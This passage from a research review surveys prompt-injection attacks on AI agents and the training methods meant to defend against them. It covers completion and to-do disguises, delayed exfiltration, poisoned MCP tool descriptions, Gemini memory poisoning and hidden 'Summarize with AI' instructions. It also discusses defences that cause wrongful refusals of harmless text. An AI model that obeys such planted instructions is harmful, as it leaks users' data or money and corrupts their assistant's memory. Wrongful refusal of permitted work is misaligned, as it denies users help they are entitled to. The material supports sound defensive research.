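| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 29.90% | 25.77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 15.46% | 16.49% |

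Training on PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in every setting except fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B. All eight agents also lost benign utility, which had been 61.86% on Qwen3-4B and 40.21% on Llama before training. On Qwen3-4B, however, utility fell less with PISmith's data than with RL-Hammer's.

These percentages are imprecise because they are based on only 40 pairs. The 47.5% and 27.5% in the top row are 19 and 11 successes, with 95% intervals of roughly 33–62% and 16–43%. Treating the two results as independent gives an interval for their difference of about −1 to 41 percentage points. In each of the other three rows, the results differ by one or two pairs, which could easily be chance.

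The 40 pairs are also atypical. To save computation, He and colleagues chose pairs on which a static attack had already succeeded against the undefended Qwen3-4B, and they reused them for every model. The rates therefore come from a stress test on known weak spots and are a poor guide to how often an attack would succeed on an ordinary task.

PISmith broke twice as many pairs as RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, but training on its attacks did not reliably produce a more robust agent than training on RL-Hammer's. These results don't show that more successful attacks make worse training data in general, or explain why PISmith's data did so badly in the top row.

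The same research group had seen a similar problem in June. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, added RL-Hammer's injections to a training set of static attacks for Qwen3-4B. The new injections clustered around two templates. After training, average ASR across five unseen families of static attack fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but ASR on one family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, or about 21 more successful attacks in 420 test pairs.

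### Building a dictionary of strategies

He and colleagues suspected that both attackers were applying a few strategies to more and more tasks. To check, they needed a way to compare attacks by strategy, which they built in four steps:

1. A small language model reads each successful injection and writes one or more strategy records. A record has a name for the strategy, the words in the injection that carry it, and an explanation of how those words redirect the agent. The explanation leaves out details of the task, such as whose documents the attacker is after.
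2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector, or list of numbers. The problem with names and account numbers largely disappears, because the explanations don't contain them.
3. An algorithm looks for 32 vectors, which the researchers call strategy primitives, that can be mixed to approximate all the explanations.
4. For each primitive, the algorithm finds the records that best account for it, and a language model uses them to write a name and description. Near-duplicates are then merged.

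Step 3 is a standard method called dictionary learning. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert X - D\Gamma \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert \Gamma \rVert_{1,1}$$

Each column of $X$ is the vector for one explanation, each column of $D$ is a primitive, and $\Gamma$ contains the weights for mixing primitives into explanations. The first term measures how far the mixtures are from the real explanations. The second term, scaled by $\alpha$, adds up the sizes of all the weights. It pushes most of them to zero, so each explanation uses only a few primitives. A thousand rewordings of the completion attack should all use the same primitive, while an attack that combines two strategies can use a primitive for each.

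The Explainability Score measures how well the dictionary accounts for a new injection. The software extracts the injection's strategy records and picks the five primitives that contribute most to each one. A larger language model, the grader, then splits the strategy into components, with a weight of 2 for each critical component and 1 for each of the others, and checks which ones the primitives explain. It gives a rating from 1 to 5. Explaining at least 95% of the total weight earns a 5 and explaining less than 30% earns a 1. The grader takes off a point if any critical component is missing, though the rating can't fall below 1. The score rescales the rating to run from 0 to 1:

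$$\text{ES} = \frac{\text{rating} - 1}{4}$$

If an injection has several records, their scores are averaged.

### Scoring a rephrased attack and a new one

PIPETTE's own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, earns a coverage reward based on this score, in addition to its reward for success:

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \text{success} \times (1 - \text{ES})$$

The success factor is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it doesn't. Without it, the attacker could earn the reward by writing gibberish, because no dictionary would explain it.

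Suppose the dictionary for the email agent contains the completion attack but not the to-do disguise. The attacker writes a completion attack in entirely new words. The grader finds two critical components: the false claim that the summary is finished and the order presented as the next task. It also finds one minor component, a polite closing. The dictionary explains all 5 points of weight, so the rating is 5, the score is 1 and the coverage reward is 0.

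Next, the attacker disguises the order as an entry on the agent's to-do list. The grader again finds two critical components, the list format and the suggestion that the agent wrote the entry. The minor component is a reminder to finish before closing the email, which resembles something in the dictionary. The dictionary therefore explains only 1 of the 5 points, or 20%, so the rating is 1 and the score is 0. If the injection works, the coverage reward is 1.

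The coverage reward has the most influence when the attacker is already doing well. PIPETTE-Red writes six injections for each case. If all six succeed, the success reward is the same for each and adds nothing to the update. If five of them are rephrased completion attacks and one is the disguise, the average coverage reward is 1/6 and the standard deviation is about 0.37. The disguise then has a coverage advantage of about 2.24, and each of the others about −0.45. PIPETTE-Red computes the advantage for each reward separately and gives coverage half the weight of success, so the disguise contributes about 1.12 to the update and each rephrased attack about −0.22.

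The attacker could still end up using only the disguise, so PIPETTE-Red rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, adding successful strategies that scored below 0.5. Once the disguise is in the dictionary, repeating it earns almost no coverage reward. The old records stay, so the completion attack won't count as new if the attacker returns to it.

### Did rewarding coverage produce better agents?

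He and colleagues first used the score to look for mode collapse in the older attackers. For each attacker, they built a series of dictionaries from its successes, adding 25 more steps' worth each time, and checked how well each one explained the ChatInject attacks. If an attacker kept finding relevant strategies, the score should have kept rising.

RL-Hammer's value levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's stalled or gradually fell after the first two dictionaries. PIPETTE-Red's eventually reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama.

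The downward drift reveals a flaw in the measure, because each dictionary used all the injections found so far and the collection can't have lost any strategies. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies crowded rare ones out of the dictionary. A low score can therefore mean that a strategy is rare in the training data rather than missing, though a defender might fail to learn it either way.

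The grader is another weak point. It is a language model with 14 billion parameters, and the researchers haven't compared its ratings with human judgements. The model that extracts the strategies is even smaller, with 1.7 billion. An attacker rewarded through these two models could learn to disguise an old strategy so that they label it as new, much as earlier attackers exploited embedding measures.

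The trained agents provide better evidence, because their ASR doesn't depend on the grader. With PIPETTE-Red's data, worst-case ASR on Qwen3-4B was 20.0% after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after fine-tuning. On Llama it was 10.0% and 5.0%. Each rate was the lowest in its setting. Across all four settings, 15 of 160 attacks succeeded, compared with 33 for RL-Hammer's data and 43 for PISmith's. Agents trained on PIPETTE-Red's data also kept more benign utility than those trained on the older data in every setting except reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, where PISmith's data did slightly better.

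But PIPETTE-Red had other advantages. It collected the most injections on both models, 8,299 and 2,112. It also worked on 12 task pairs per step, while the other attackers worked on four and wrote more injections for each. Over 250 steps, it made 3,000 visits in total to the 560 pairs, compared with 1,000 for each of the others. Some of the improvement may have come from practising on each pair more often. Running PIPETTE-Red without the coverage reward would have shown how much that reward contributed, but He and colleagues don't report doing so.

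Their June study tested a similar diversity reward, with mixed results. They ran RL-Hammer with and without it and trained a new defender on the attacks from each 50-step phase. Without the reward, ChatInject's success rate against these defenders rose from 20% in the first phase to 25% in the last. With it, the rate fell from 50% to 20%. The trends favour the diversity reward, but its best defender, trained on the last phase, only matched the one trained on the first phase without the reward.

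### The finished PIPETTE agents

The complete method also trains the defender differently, in a stage called PIPETTE-Blue. Before each tool call, the agent has to reason about whether the latest data contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the call serves the user's task. A judge model rewards the agent for making these checks.

A further reward scores every token, or piece of a word, that the agent writes. During training the developer knows exactly where the injection is, so the same model can estimate how likely it would have been to write that token under two different notes. The note $z^+$ tells it to ignore the injection and $z^-$ tells it to obey. The reward for token $y_j$ is

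$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid H', z^+, y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid H', z^-, y_{<j})}$$

where $H'$ is the input with the injection in it and $y_{<j}$ is what the agent has written so far in this step. A token that was more likely under the safe note gets a positive reward. An agent that resists the injection but abandons the summary can now get credit for the part it did well.

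On Qwen3-4B, plain reinforcement learning on PIPETTE-Red's attacks provided most of the protection against ChatInject, reducing ASR from 46.19% to 3.57%. Adding the reasoning checks and token reward lowered ASR further to 1.43%, but their main benefit was to utility. They raised benign utility from 59.79% to 64.95%, slightly above the undefended agent's 61.86%.

The final test used the same 40 pairs and three models. It included Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD for comparison. SecOPD is a defence that trains an agent to imitate a teacher that receives the data without the injection.

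| Model | Defence | ASR, TAP | ASR, evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in instruction hierarchy only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

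The drops on the two larger models are far too big to be due to chance, even with 40 pairs. But Qwen3.6-27B's utility under attack also fell, from 97.5% to 87.5% with TAP and to 90.0% with the evolutionary search. Its benign utility hardly changed, at 92.78% compared with 93.81%.

Both searches used a small attacker model, so a stronger one might do better. PIPETTE also goes through its two stages only once, so, as He and colleagues point out, it can't find weaknesses that appear only after the agent has been trained.

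### Measuring coverage with a fixed taxonomy

A strategy dictionary is built from whatever one attacker happened to find, which makes it hard to compare attackers. Damianakis and Psounis instead wrote a fixed taxonomy, PIAtlas. They start from the attacker's request, such as forwarding the tax documents, and ask which other parts of the injection could change to make the agent comply. They found six:

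| Class | What the attacker changes | Example with the email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Makes the forwarding a step in the summary |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | Formats the order like a tool result |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read it | Writes the order in another language |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Says that the user's accountant is waiting |
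| Scenario framing | The situation | Tells the agent that it is in a simulation |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply | Forbids the agent to refuse or ask questions |

The classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. For each task, the attacker, AutoPI, has a language model write an injection for each sub-technique in turn, then rework the failures with advice from a judge model. It stops at the first success.

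Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with other attackers on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the agent. The most successful was Climbing the Hill, which trains by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust models. With equal computing power, it broke 84.1% of the tasks, compared with 42.9% for AutoPI. But in longer runs, Climbing the Hill's successes covered 21 of the 34 techniques, while AutoPI's covered 31. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful injections claimed some kind of authority.

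AutoPI showed the same trade-off when it refined one strong attack from the benchmark instead of working through the checklist. It broke 67.0% of the tasks with the same number of attempts, but its successful attacks covered only 20 techniques.

AutoPI searches with the same taxonomy that measures its coverage, which gives it an advantage. To limit this advantage, Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label every injection without knowing which attacker wrote it. They also compared equal numbers of successful attacks. With 98 each, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average and Climbing the Hill covered 16.5. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner, the best of the other attackers, was much smaller, at 22.9 to 20.4.

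The measure also counts a technique as covered after a single success, so a technique that worked on one task counts the same as one that worked on hundreds. AutoPI's injections are more varied than Climbing the Hill's, but nobody has yet trained a defender on them, so whether they make better training data is unknown.

### Are new attacks mostly recombinations?

All of these methods assume that an endless variety of attacks draws on a manageable number of strategies. The Explainability Score and the idea of using a strategy dictionary come from *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, a 2026 study of jailbreaks by Dabas and colleagues. As He and colleagues summarise it, later jailbreaks often reuse and recombine strategies from earlier ones. Damianakis and Psounis report that the study also found that models resisted unseen jailbreaks better when their training covered more of these strategies, even with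 the same amount of training data. PIPETTE lacks an equivalent comparison for injections.

Injections seem to follow the same pattern. Among the 4,663 benchmark templates that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, the median template combined three techniques from two classes. They also mapped 13 publicly reported incidents, and none needed more than three classes. When they went through 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classification schemes, none required a seventh class. (About half of those categories described something else, such as the attacker's goal.)

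If most new attacks are recombinations, a developer can make real progress by covering their parts. But the agent must also resist those parts in combination, and PIPETTE's coverage reward doesn't encourage the attacker to try new combinations. A completion attack joined to a to-do disguise earns no coverage reward once the dictionary contains both, even if no one has combined them before. An agent that resists each separately will probably do better against the pair, but none of these studies tests that directly.

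The evidence from the taxonomy is also weaker than it looks, because its classes are broad enough to fit almost any attack, including ones that are new to the agent. For example, GPT-Red discovered a fake chain-of-thought attack that almost always worked on GPT-5.1. PIAtlas classifies forged reasoning under fabricated conversation turns, a familiar kind of structural spoofing, so by its classes this attack was not new.

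Coverage rewards help less with any strategies the attacker is unlikely to write, because they can make it keep a new strategy only after it has written one. PIPETTE-Red starts as a copy of the agent it attacks, so it may be unlikely to produce attacks that a different model or a person would try. AutoPI can sweep only what is already on its list. PIAtlas adds a class only after the new mechanism has appeared in at least three independent sources or incidents, so a new kind of attack could be in use for some time before the checklist included it.

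A dictionary could still be useful when someone else discovers the attack. If a researcher or customer reports an injection that worked, the developer can score it against the training data. A high score suggests that the agent trained against the strategy but didn't learn to resist it, so the training needs to change. A low score suggests that the search missed the strategy or rarely used it, and the developer can give the attacker the reported injection as an example to build on.

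## Which attacks does the training set-up itself rule out?

Before training starts, developers decide what the attacker model can edit, what counts as a successful attack and when a run ends. Even a perfect search can't find an attack that these rules exclude.

### Five choices that limit the attacks

ARLAS, which Wang and colleagues used to co-train an attacker and a web agent, has simple rules, so it is easy to see which attacks the rules exclude.

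| Choice | Rule in ARLAS | Example of an attack it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can edit | It adds text at a random line of a web page | An instruction in the description of a tool |
| Which harms the verifier recognises | A tool call contains the exact text of a private detail | A password sent with its letters reversed |
| Which tools and media exist | Browser actions on a text version of the page | An instruction inside a picture |
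| How long a run lasts | Five steps | An instruction that takes effect the next day |
| Which goals the attacker has | Leaking the user's private details | Ordering the wrong product |

Wang and colleagues chose to study a single risk and note that a different reward would extend the method to other risks. Still, an agent trained under these rules gets no direct practice against anything in the right-hand column.

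A gap in the verifier can do more harm than the other limits. Suppose an injection gets the agent to enter the user's address, 12 Mill Lane, as "number twelve, on the lane named after the mill". A verifier that only matches strings would miss the leak. If the agent then finishes its task, it earns +1 and the attacker earns −1. The update makes the agent more likely to leak addresses this way and the attacker less likely to try this attack again. A language model judge would probably detect the paraphrase, though an injection could fool the judge too.

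Any verifier built around the attacker goals used in training can miss attacks with other goals. If every attacker in training wants the email agent to forward documents, the verifier only has to inspect outgoing mail. A real attacker might instead want the agent's summary to leave out a warning from the user's bank. The verifier would then record a successful defence because the agent forwarded nothing.

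Training needs some limits on the attacker. If the attacker could rewrite the user's request and every message in the inbox, the agent would have no way to know what the user wanted. Looser limits also give the search more possible attacks to cover with the same computing power. The limits therefore need to match what real attackers can do, which developers have to guess.

### Attacks that take effect later

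Most public test attacks tell the agent to take the harmful action immediately. For *CoDeL*, a study from September 2026, researchers rewrote 48 of AgentDojo's attacks by hand to delay that action. Each new version presented it as part of a plausible task and gave the agent several reasonable tool calls to make first. The attacker's goal, the injection's position and the targeted tool stayed the same.

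In the email example, the original attack might be an order to forward the tax documents immediately. The rewritten attack might look like a year-end filing notice, with instructions to finish the summary, set a reminder and then send the documents to an "accountant".

| Defence | ASR, original attacks | ASR, rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 6.2% | 20.8% |
| PIGuard | 14.6% | 33.3% |
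| TSGuard | 8.3% | 54.2% |

TSGuard, like PIGuard, is a separate model that screens what an agent reads or does. Of the 48 attacks, seven more succeeded against Meta-SecAlign after the rewriting, and 22 more succeeded against TSGuard. The rewritten attacks are more plausible as well as slower, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the better disguise.

The usual threat model allows these attacks, since they occupy the same part of the same tool result, but the format of the training examples can still exclude them. Meta-SecAlign trains on single responses to text containing an injection, so its examples can't include a harmful action that comes several tool calls later.

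### How CoDeL searches for delayed attacks

CoDeL trains an agent against attacks that a search finds anew in each round. The researchers measure delay as the number of steps between the injection and the agent's first deviation from the user's task:

$$\Lambda = t_{\text{dev}} - t_{\text{inj}}, \qquad \tilde{\Lambda} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{\max(0, \Lambda)}{\max(|T_{\text{clean}}|, |T_{\text{attacked}}|)}\right)$$

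Here $t_{\text{inj}}$ is the step at which the injection appears, and $t_{\text{dev}}$ is the step at which the agent first acts on it. $|T_{\text{clean}}|$ and $|T_{\text{attacked}}|$ are the lengths of the runs without and with the attack. Suppose the email agent reads the false notice at step 2 and starts sending the documents at step 5. If the clean run takes six steps and the attacked run eight, the delay $\Lambda$ is 3 and the normalised delay $\tilde{\Lambda}$ is 3/8. A language model finds the deviation by comparing the two runs.

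The search keeps a tree for each user task. The first level of the tree is the step at which to inject, the second is the attack method and the third is the exact text. Twenty hand-written attack patterns provide the first methods, and another language model, GLM-5.2, proposes new methods and texts. At each level, the search picks the branch $v$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{N_v^{\text{succ}}}{N_v}\,\tilde{\Lambda}_v + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_u}{N_v}}$$

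$N_v$ counts the attacks tried through that branch, $N_v^{\text{succ}}$ counts the successes, and $\tilde{\Lambda}_v$ is their average normalised delay. $N_u$ counts the attacks tried through the parent. The first term is larger for branches whose attacks succeed often and after longer delays, and the second is larger for branches that the search has rarely tried. The constant $C$ is 1.414.

Suppose the search has tried two methods ten times each. One succeeded six times with an average delay of 0.1, for a first term of 0.06. The other succeeded three times with an average delay of 0.5, for a first term of 0.15. The second term is about 0.77 for both, so the search picks the slower method even though it succeeds half as often. But the second term is much larger than the 0.09 gap between their first terms, so the search soon returns to the faster one.

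Each round runs 15 attacks per task against the current agent. The trees carry over to the next round, so methods the agent has learned to resist gradually lose priority.

### How CoDeL rewards the agent

The first round fine-tunes the agent on clean runs, runs in which it resisted the attack, and corrected versions of runs in which it failed. A corrected run keeps the agent's actions up to the mistake, replaces the mistake with a refusal, and continues with the user's task.

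Later rounds use reinforcement learning. The agent writes eight possible next steps from a point after the injection, and language models judge each one on safety and on progress with the user's task.

| Judgement | Good | In between | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | +2 for resisting the injection | −0.5 if the judge can't tell | −8 for obeying it |
| Progress | +1.2 for advancing the task | −0.15 for a harmless detour | −2.5 for wasting the step |

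There is also a small penalty for badly formatted output. The researchers chose the −8 by working out when the agent should refuse to act on suspicious text. If the text is harmless, acting on it earns 2 + 1.2 = 3.2. If it is an attack, acting earns −8 − 2.5 = −10.5. Stopping earns 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 in both cases. The agent does equally well either way when the probability of an attack, $p$, satisfies

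$$3.2(1-p) - 10.5p = -0.5$$

which gives $p = 3.7/13.7$, or about 27%. With a penalty of −12 the threshold would fall to about 21%, and the researchers expected the agent to refuse too much.

This calculation is probably less reliable for the trained agent, because the training method standardises the safety scores within each group of eight before adding them to the progress scores. If every response in the group either resists or obeys, the standardised scores are the same whether the penalty for obeying is 8 points or 1. The 27% threshold therefore applies to the raw rewards, and the trained agent may have a different one.

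The update also gives more weight to successful delayed attacks, multiplying their advantage by $1 + 1.5\tilde{\Lambda}$, or about 1.56 for the attack on the email agent.

### Did CoDeL work on attacks it had not seen?

On AgentDojo's ordinary attacks, CoDeL lowered the attack success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 36.4% to 4.2%. Utility under attack rose from 43.2% to 83.1%, and benign utility from 63.2% to 77.9%. Without the progress reward, utility under attack was only 49.2%, so scoring the two goals separately seems to have prevented much needless refusal.

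The results for Llama-3.1-8B were less one-sided. Meta-SecAlign had a lower attack success rate than CoDeL (2.5% vs. 5.1%) but completed fewer tasks under attack (61.0% vs. 79.7%).

The researchers then ran three tests without further training. On AutoDojo, whose attacks adapt to the defence, CoDeL's ASR was 8.1% and Meta-SecAlign's was 18.9%. On ASPI, another adaptive set, the rates were 12.4% and 17.5%. The third test, LatentDojo, has 132 delayed attacks. PIGuard's ASR rose from 26.3% on the attacks with the shortest delays to 42.1% on those with the longest. CoDeL's ASR was the lowest of the four defences throughout.

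LatentDojo favours CoDeL because the benchmark's attacks come from CoDeL's own search, run against an agent that never improved. One of these attacks adds a false correction to a landlord's rent notice. The agent first updates the standing order, as the user wanted, then sends €50 of invented arrears to the attacker. AutoDojo and ASPI give better evidence because other groups built them, but like LatentDojo, they use AgentDojo's tasks.

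Rewarding delay led the search to stronger attacks. Against a frozen agent, the search's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2% with the delay reward, but only to about 51% when the search rewarded success alone. The trained agent benefited less. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded against it 7.0% of the time when the search had not used the delay reward and 4.2% when it had.

CoDeL also has limits. Its attacker can only write text into a tool result, and the researchers kept an attack for LatentDojo only if it achieved its goal through one specified tool. They trained only 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, and suggest that larger models might notice a delayed attack sooner but might also follow a plausible instruction more readily.

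### What does the agent learn instead of the rule?

Developers want an agent to learn that the user gives instructions and tool results supply information. But if every training attack shares some superficial feature, the agent can do equally well by learning to react to that feature.

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortcuts in models trained with StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that place the training attacks at the end of the text. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A Llama-3 model trained with StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90%. Without StruQ training, the same model refused the second question 4% of the time. A Mistral model trained with SecAlign refused the first question 1.1% of the time and the second 89.6%.

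StruQ was designed to teach the model to ignore a second instruction when it appears in data, but the model seems to have learned a simpler rule, to ignore whatever comes last.

Single words had a similar effect. Li and colleagues added words that are common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", to harmless requests. Adding one such word raised wrongful refusals by up to 50%, while adding random technical terms of similar length did not.

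Meta-SecAlign varied the position of its training injections, which removes one clue an agent could use to spot them, but the agent may rely on other clues that nobody has thought to vary. One may be the abruptness of the injected demand, which would help explain why the slower, better disguised attacks in CoDeL's test worked so well.

These shortcuts make the agent refuse harmless text that has the suspicious feature and obey attacks that lack it. Li and colleagues measured only the first kind of error, but a test on attacks that resemble the training data would miss both.

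### Role confusion

The distinction between user and data may also be weak inside the model. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models use the developer's labels to tell who is speaking.

The researchers took ordinary web text and put the same passages under each of five labels: system, user, private reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from a model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the label's effect on that activity.

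Next, they took real messages that people had written to chatbots, relabelled them as tool output, and ran the probe on them. The style of the text mattered much more than its label. In all four models they tested, the probe gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool. If the models had relied on the labels, the probe should have classed nearly all of the text as tool output.

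This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues took one command, to upload a secret file, and hid it in web pages using 212 different framings. Some framings stated that the command came from the user. They ran 1,000 attacks and grouped them by how strongly the probe identified the command as user text. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

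The framings could differ in persuasiveness as well as in apparent source, so this result alone doesn't prove that confusion causes success. The link remained, though, when the researchers accounted for the source each framing claimed. A test with fake chain-of-thought attacks gives stronger evidence. When the researchers reworded the forged reasoning to remove the model's usual style but kept the argument, the attacks' success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

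Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences work by memorising known attacks. They argue that such a defence must also make the agent suspicious of legitimate text. For example, an agent that learns to distrust any request to upload a file will hesitate when the user asks for an upload, and one that learns to distrust text resembling its own reasoning must also doubt its real reasoning.

The conclusion is probably too sweeping. Attacks rarely succeeded when the command did not register as user text, so the models' distinction between user text and other text does seem to give some protection. But an attacker can change how a command registers by rewording it. The study also didn't probe the same model before and after adversarial training, which would show whether training had sharpened that distinction or had only taught the model to recognise more attacks.

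### Unforeseen adversaries in image research

Research on image classifiers had already shown that resistance to one kind of attack may carry over poorly to another. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 classifiers against eight kinds of image distortion. The standard kind, $L_\infty$, changes every pixel by up to a fixed amount. Others warp the image, alter its compressed form or add patterns resembling fog and snow.

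Each classifier's score compares its accuracy under an attack with that of classifiers trained against the same attack. A score of 100 means the accuracies are equal. The table shows classifiers trained only on $L_\infty$ attacks, and the last column gives their average score across six kinds of attack that were not used in their training.

| Largest pixel change in training | Accuracy on clean images | Score against $L_\infty$ | Average score against six other attacks |
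|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some training against $L_\infty$ attacks also helped against other attacks. Beyond a pixel change of about 4, stronger training kept improving the score against $L_\infty$ attacks for a while but lowered the average score against the others. Part of that decline probably reflects lower accuracy on clean images. Even the most heavily trained classifier did better on unseen attacks than one with no adversarial training.

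A developer who tested only against $L_\infty$ attacks would have chosen the classifier trained at 16, although the one trained at 4 did better against unfamiliar attacks and on clean images.

Language models start with much broader knowledge than these classifiers, so the numbers don't transfer to agents. But a developer who tests an agent only on the kind of injection it trained on can also choose the wrong model.

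### Tool descriptions

In 2025 and 2026, researchers found several attacks on real products through routes that the common training set-ups leave out. One route is the tool description, a short text that a tool's supplier writes and from which an agent learns how to use the tool. Many agents load tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services.

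Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes a tool advertised as adding two numbers. Its description contained a hidden instruction to read private files and pass their contents along as an extra input. When the researchers connected the tool to Cursor, a coding agent, Cursor sent the attacker the user's login keys. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its dialog didn't show the stolen data.

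In a second experiment, the description of the adding tool told the agent to redirect all email to the attacker. The agent obeyed while using a separate, trustworthy email tool, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack therefore works even if the agent never calls the malicious tool. Invariant Labs also warned that a supplier could change a description after the user had approved it.

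The attack violated the assumption that only tool results are untrusted. Training an agent to ignore instructions in tool results wouldn't directly address it, because the agent has to follow a tool's description to use the tool. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) cites a study in which StruQ and SecAlign both failed against attacks of this kind.

Later work on MCP security still gave little attention to poisoned tool descriptions. According to *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), they made up less than 1.58% of the dataset behind one defence designed for MCP. Some defences that don't train the agent also miss these attacks. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) describes how MELON, which looks for signs that tool results are steering the agent, misses instructions in the tool descriptions.

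### Stored memory

Some assistants save facts about the user for later conversations. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a security researcher describes using a document to plant false memories in Google's Gemini. The OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) dates the incident to February 2025 and names Johann Rehberger as one of the researchers.

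Gemini generally avoided sensitive tools, including the memory tool, while it was processing untrusted data. The attack got around this by delaying the tool call until the user's next message. The user asked for a summary of a document, and hidden text in the document made Gemini add a conditional instruction to the end of the summary. If the user replied with a common word such as "yes", Gemini was to save the attacker's false facts to memory. The summary ended with a friendly question that invited such a reply. When the user answered, Gemini treated the answer as a request to use the memory tool.

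This attack broke the assumptions that an injection acts while the agent is reading it and that its effects end with the conversation. But it needed the user to keep chatting, and Google rated both its likelihood and its impact as low.

A training set-up with only one conversation per run can't represent the lasting harm. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, uses a sequence of $T$ sessions. Memory after session $t$ is

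$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

where $\tau_t$ is the record of that session and $U$ is whatever the memory system does to store it. The attacker adds text once, in session $t_0$, and success counts in a later session. This requires $t_0 < T$, so if $T$ is 1, there is no session in which the attacker could act.

### Instructions that arrive as the user's own

Attackers can also poison an assistant's memory without injecting anything into a tool result. Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were putting hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled message, which contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

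Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in fields including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses. Free software made the buttons easy to add. Microsoft counted attempts, and their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

In this attack, the instruction is labelled as coming from the user, whom agents learn to obey. The goal also differs from those in most training, because the attack leaks no data and moves no money, so a verifier that checks for theft would miss it. The request resembles a sincere one, since people do ask assistants to remember sources they like. To train against this attack, a developer would need to let the attacker write part of the user's message and have a verifier that could tell whether the preference was the user's or the attacker's.

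Some attacks work even when the model reads its input correctly. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes Manifold Security's research on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant ran any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicked, but its software never checked that the click was real. Another browser extension could forge a click and make Claude read the user's email. The model received a genuine built-in task, so training it to recognise malicious text would not have helped.

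## How well do trained agents hold up when the attacker adapts to them?

An attacker can often succeed through a route that the training covered by putting text in an email or a web page, watching what the agent does, and improving the text. A fixed benchmark doesn't test this adaptation, so a low attack success rate (ASR) shows only that one set of old injections has mostly stopped working.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

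Suppose that each injection sent to the email agent succeeds with probability $p$, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1%, the agent resists 100 attempts in a row with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so the attacker gets through at least once 63% of the time. Training that cuts $p$ to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but an attacker who sends 1,000 emails instead of 100 still gets through 63% of the time.

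An agent that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. If each attack has a 3% chance of succeeding, the agent will resist 100 in a row about 5% of the time, so a developer can't confidently rule out a 3% success rate from a perfect score on 100 attacks. At that rate, a real attacker who makes 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

Real attempts are not independent, though, partly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose one task in ten is vulnerable to 10% of injections and the other nine are vulnerable to none. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each task will succeed on only 10% of tasks instead of 63%.

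In a public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. If they had spread those attempts evenly over the 37 scenarios, each scenario would have faced about 324. With an independent 0.5% chance of success per attempt, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios. They broke 13, or 35%. They did not spread their attempts evenly, which may explain part of the gap.

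Anthropic's own tests, as quoted by Superalign, show the same pattern. An automated attacker succeeded against a computer-use agent, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, 17.8% of the time when given one attempt and 78.6% when given 200. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach about 79%.

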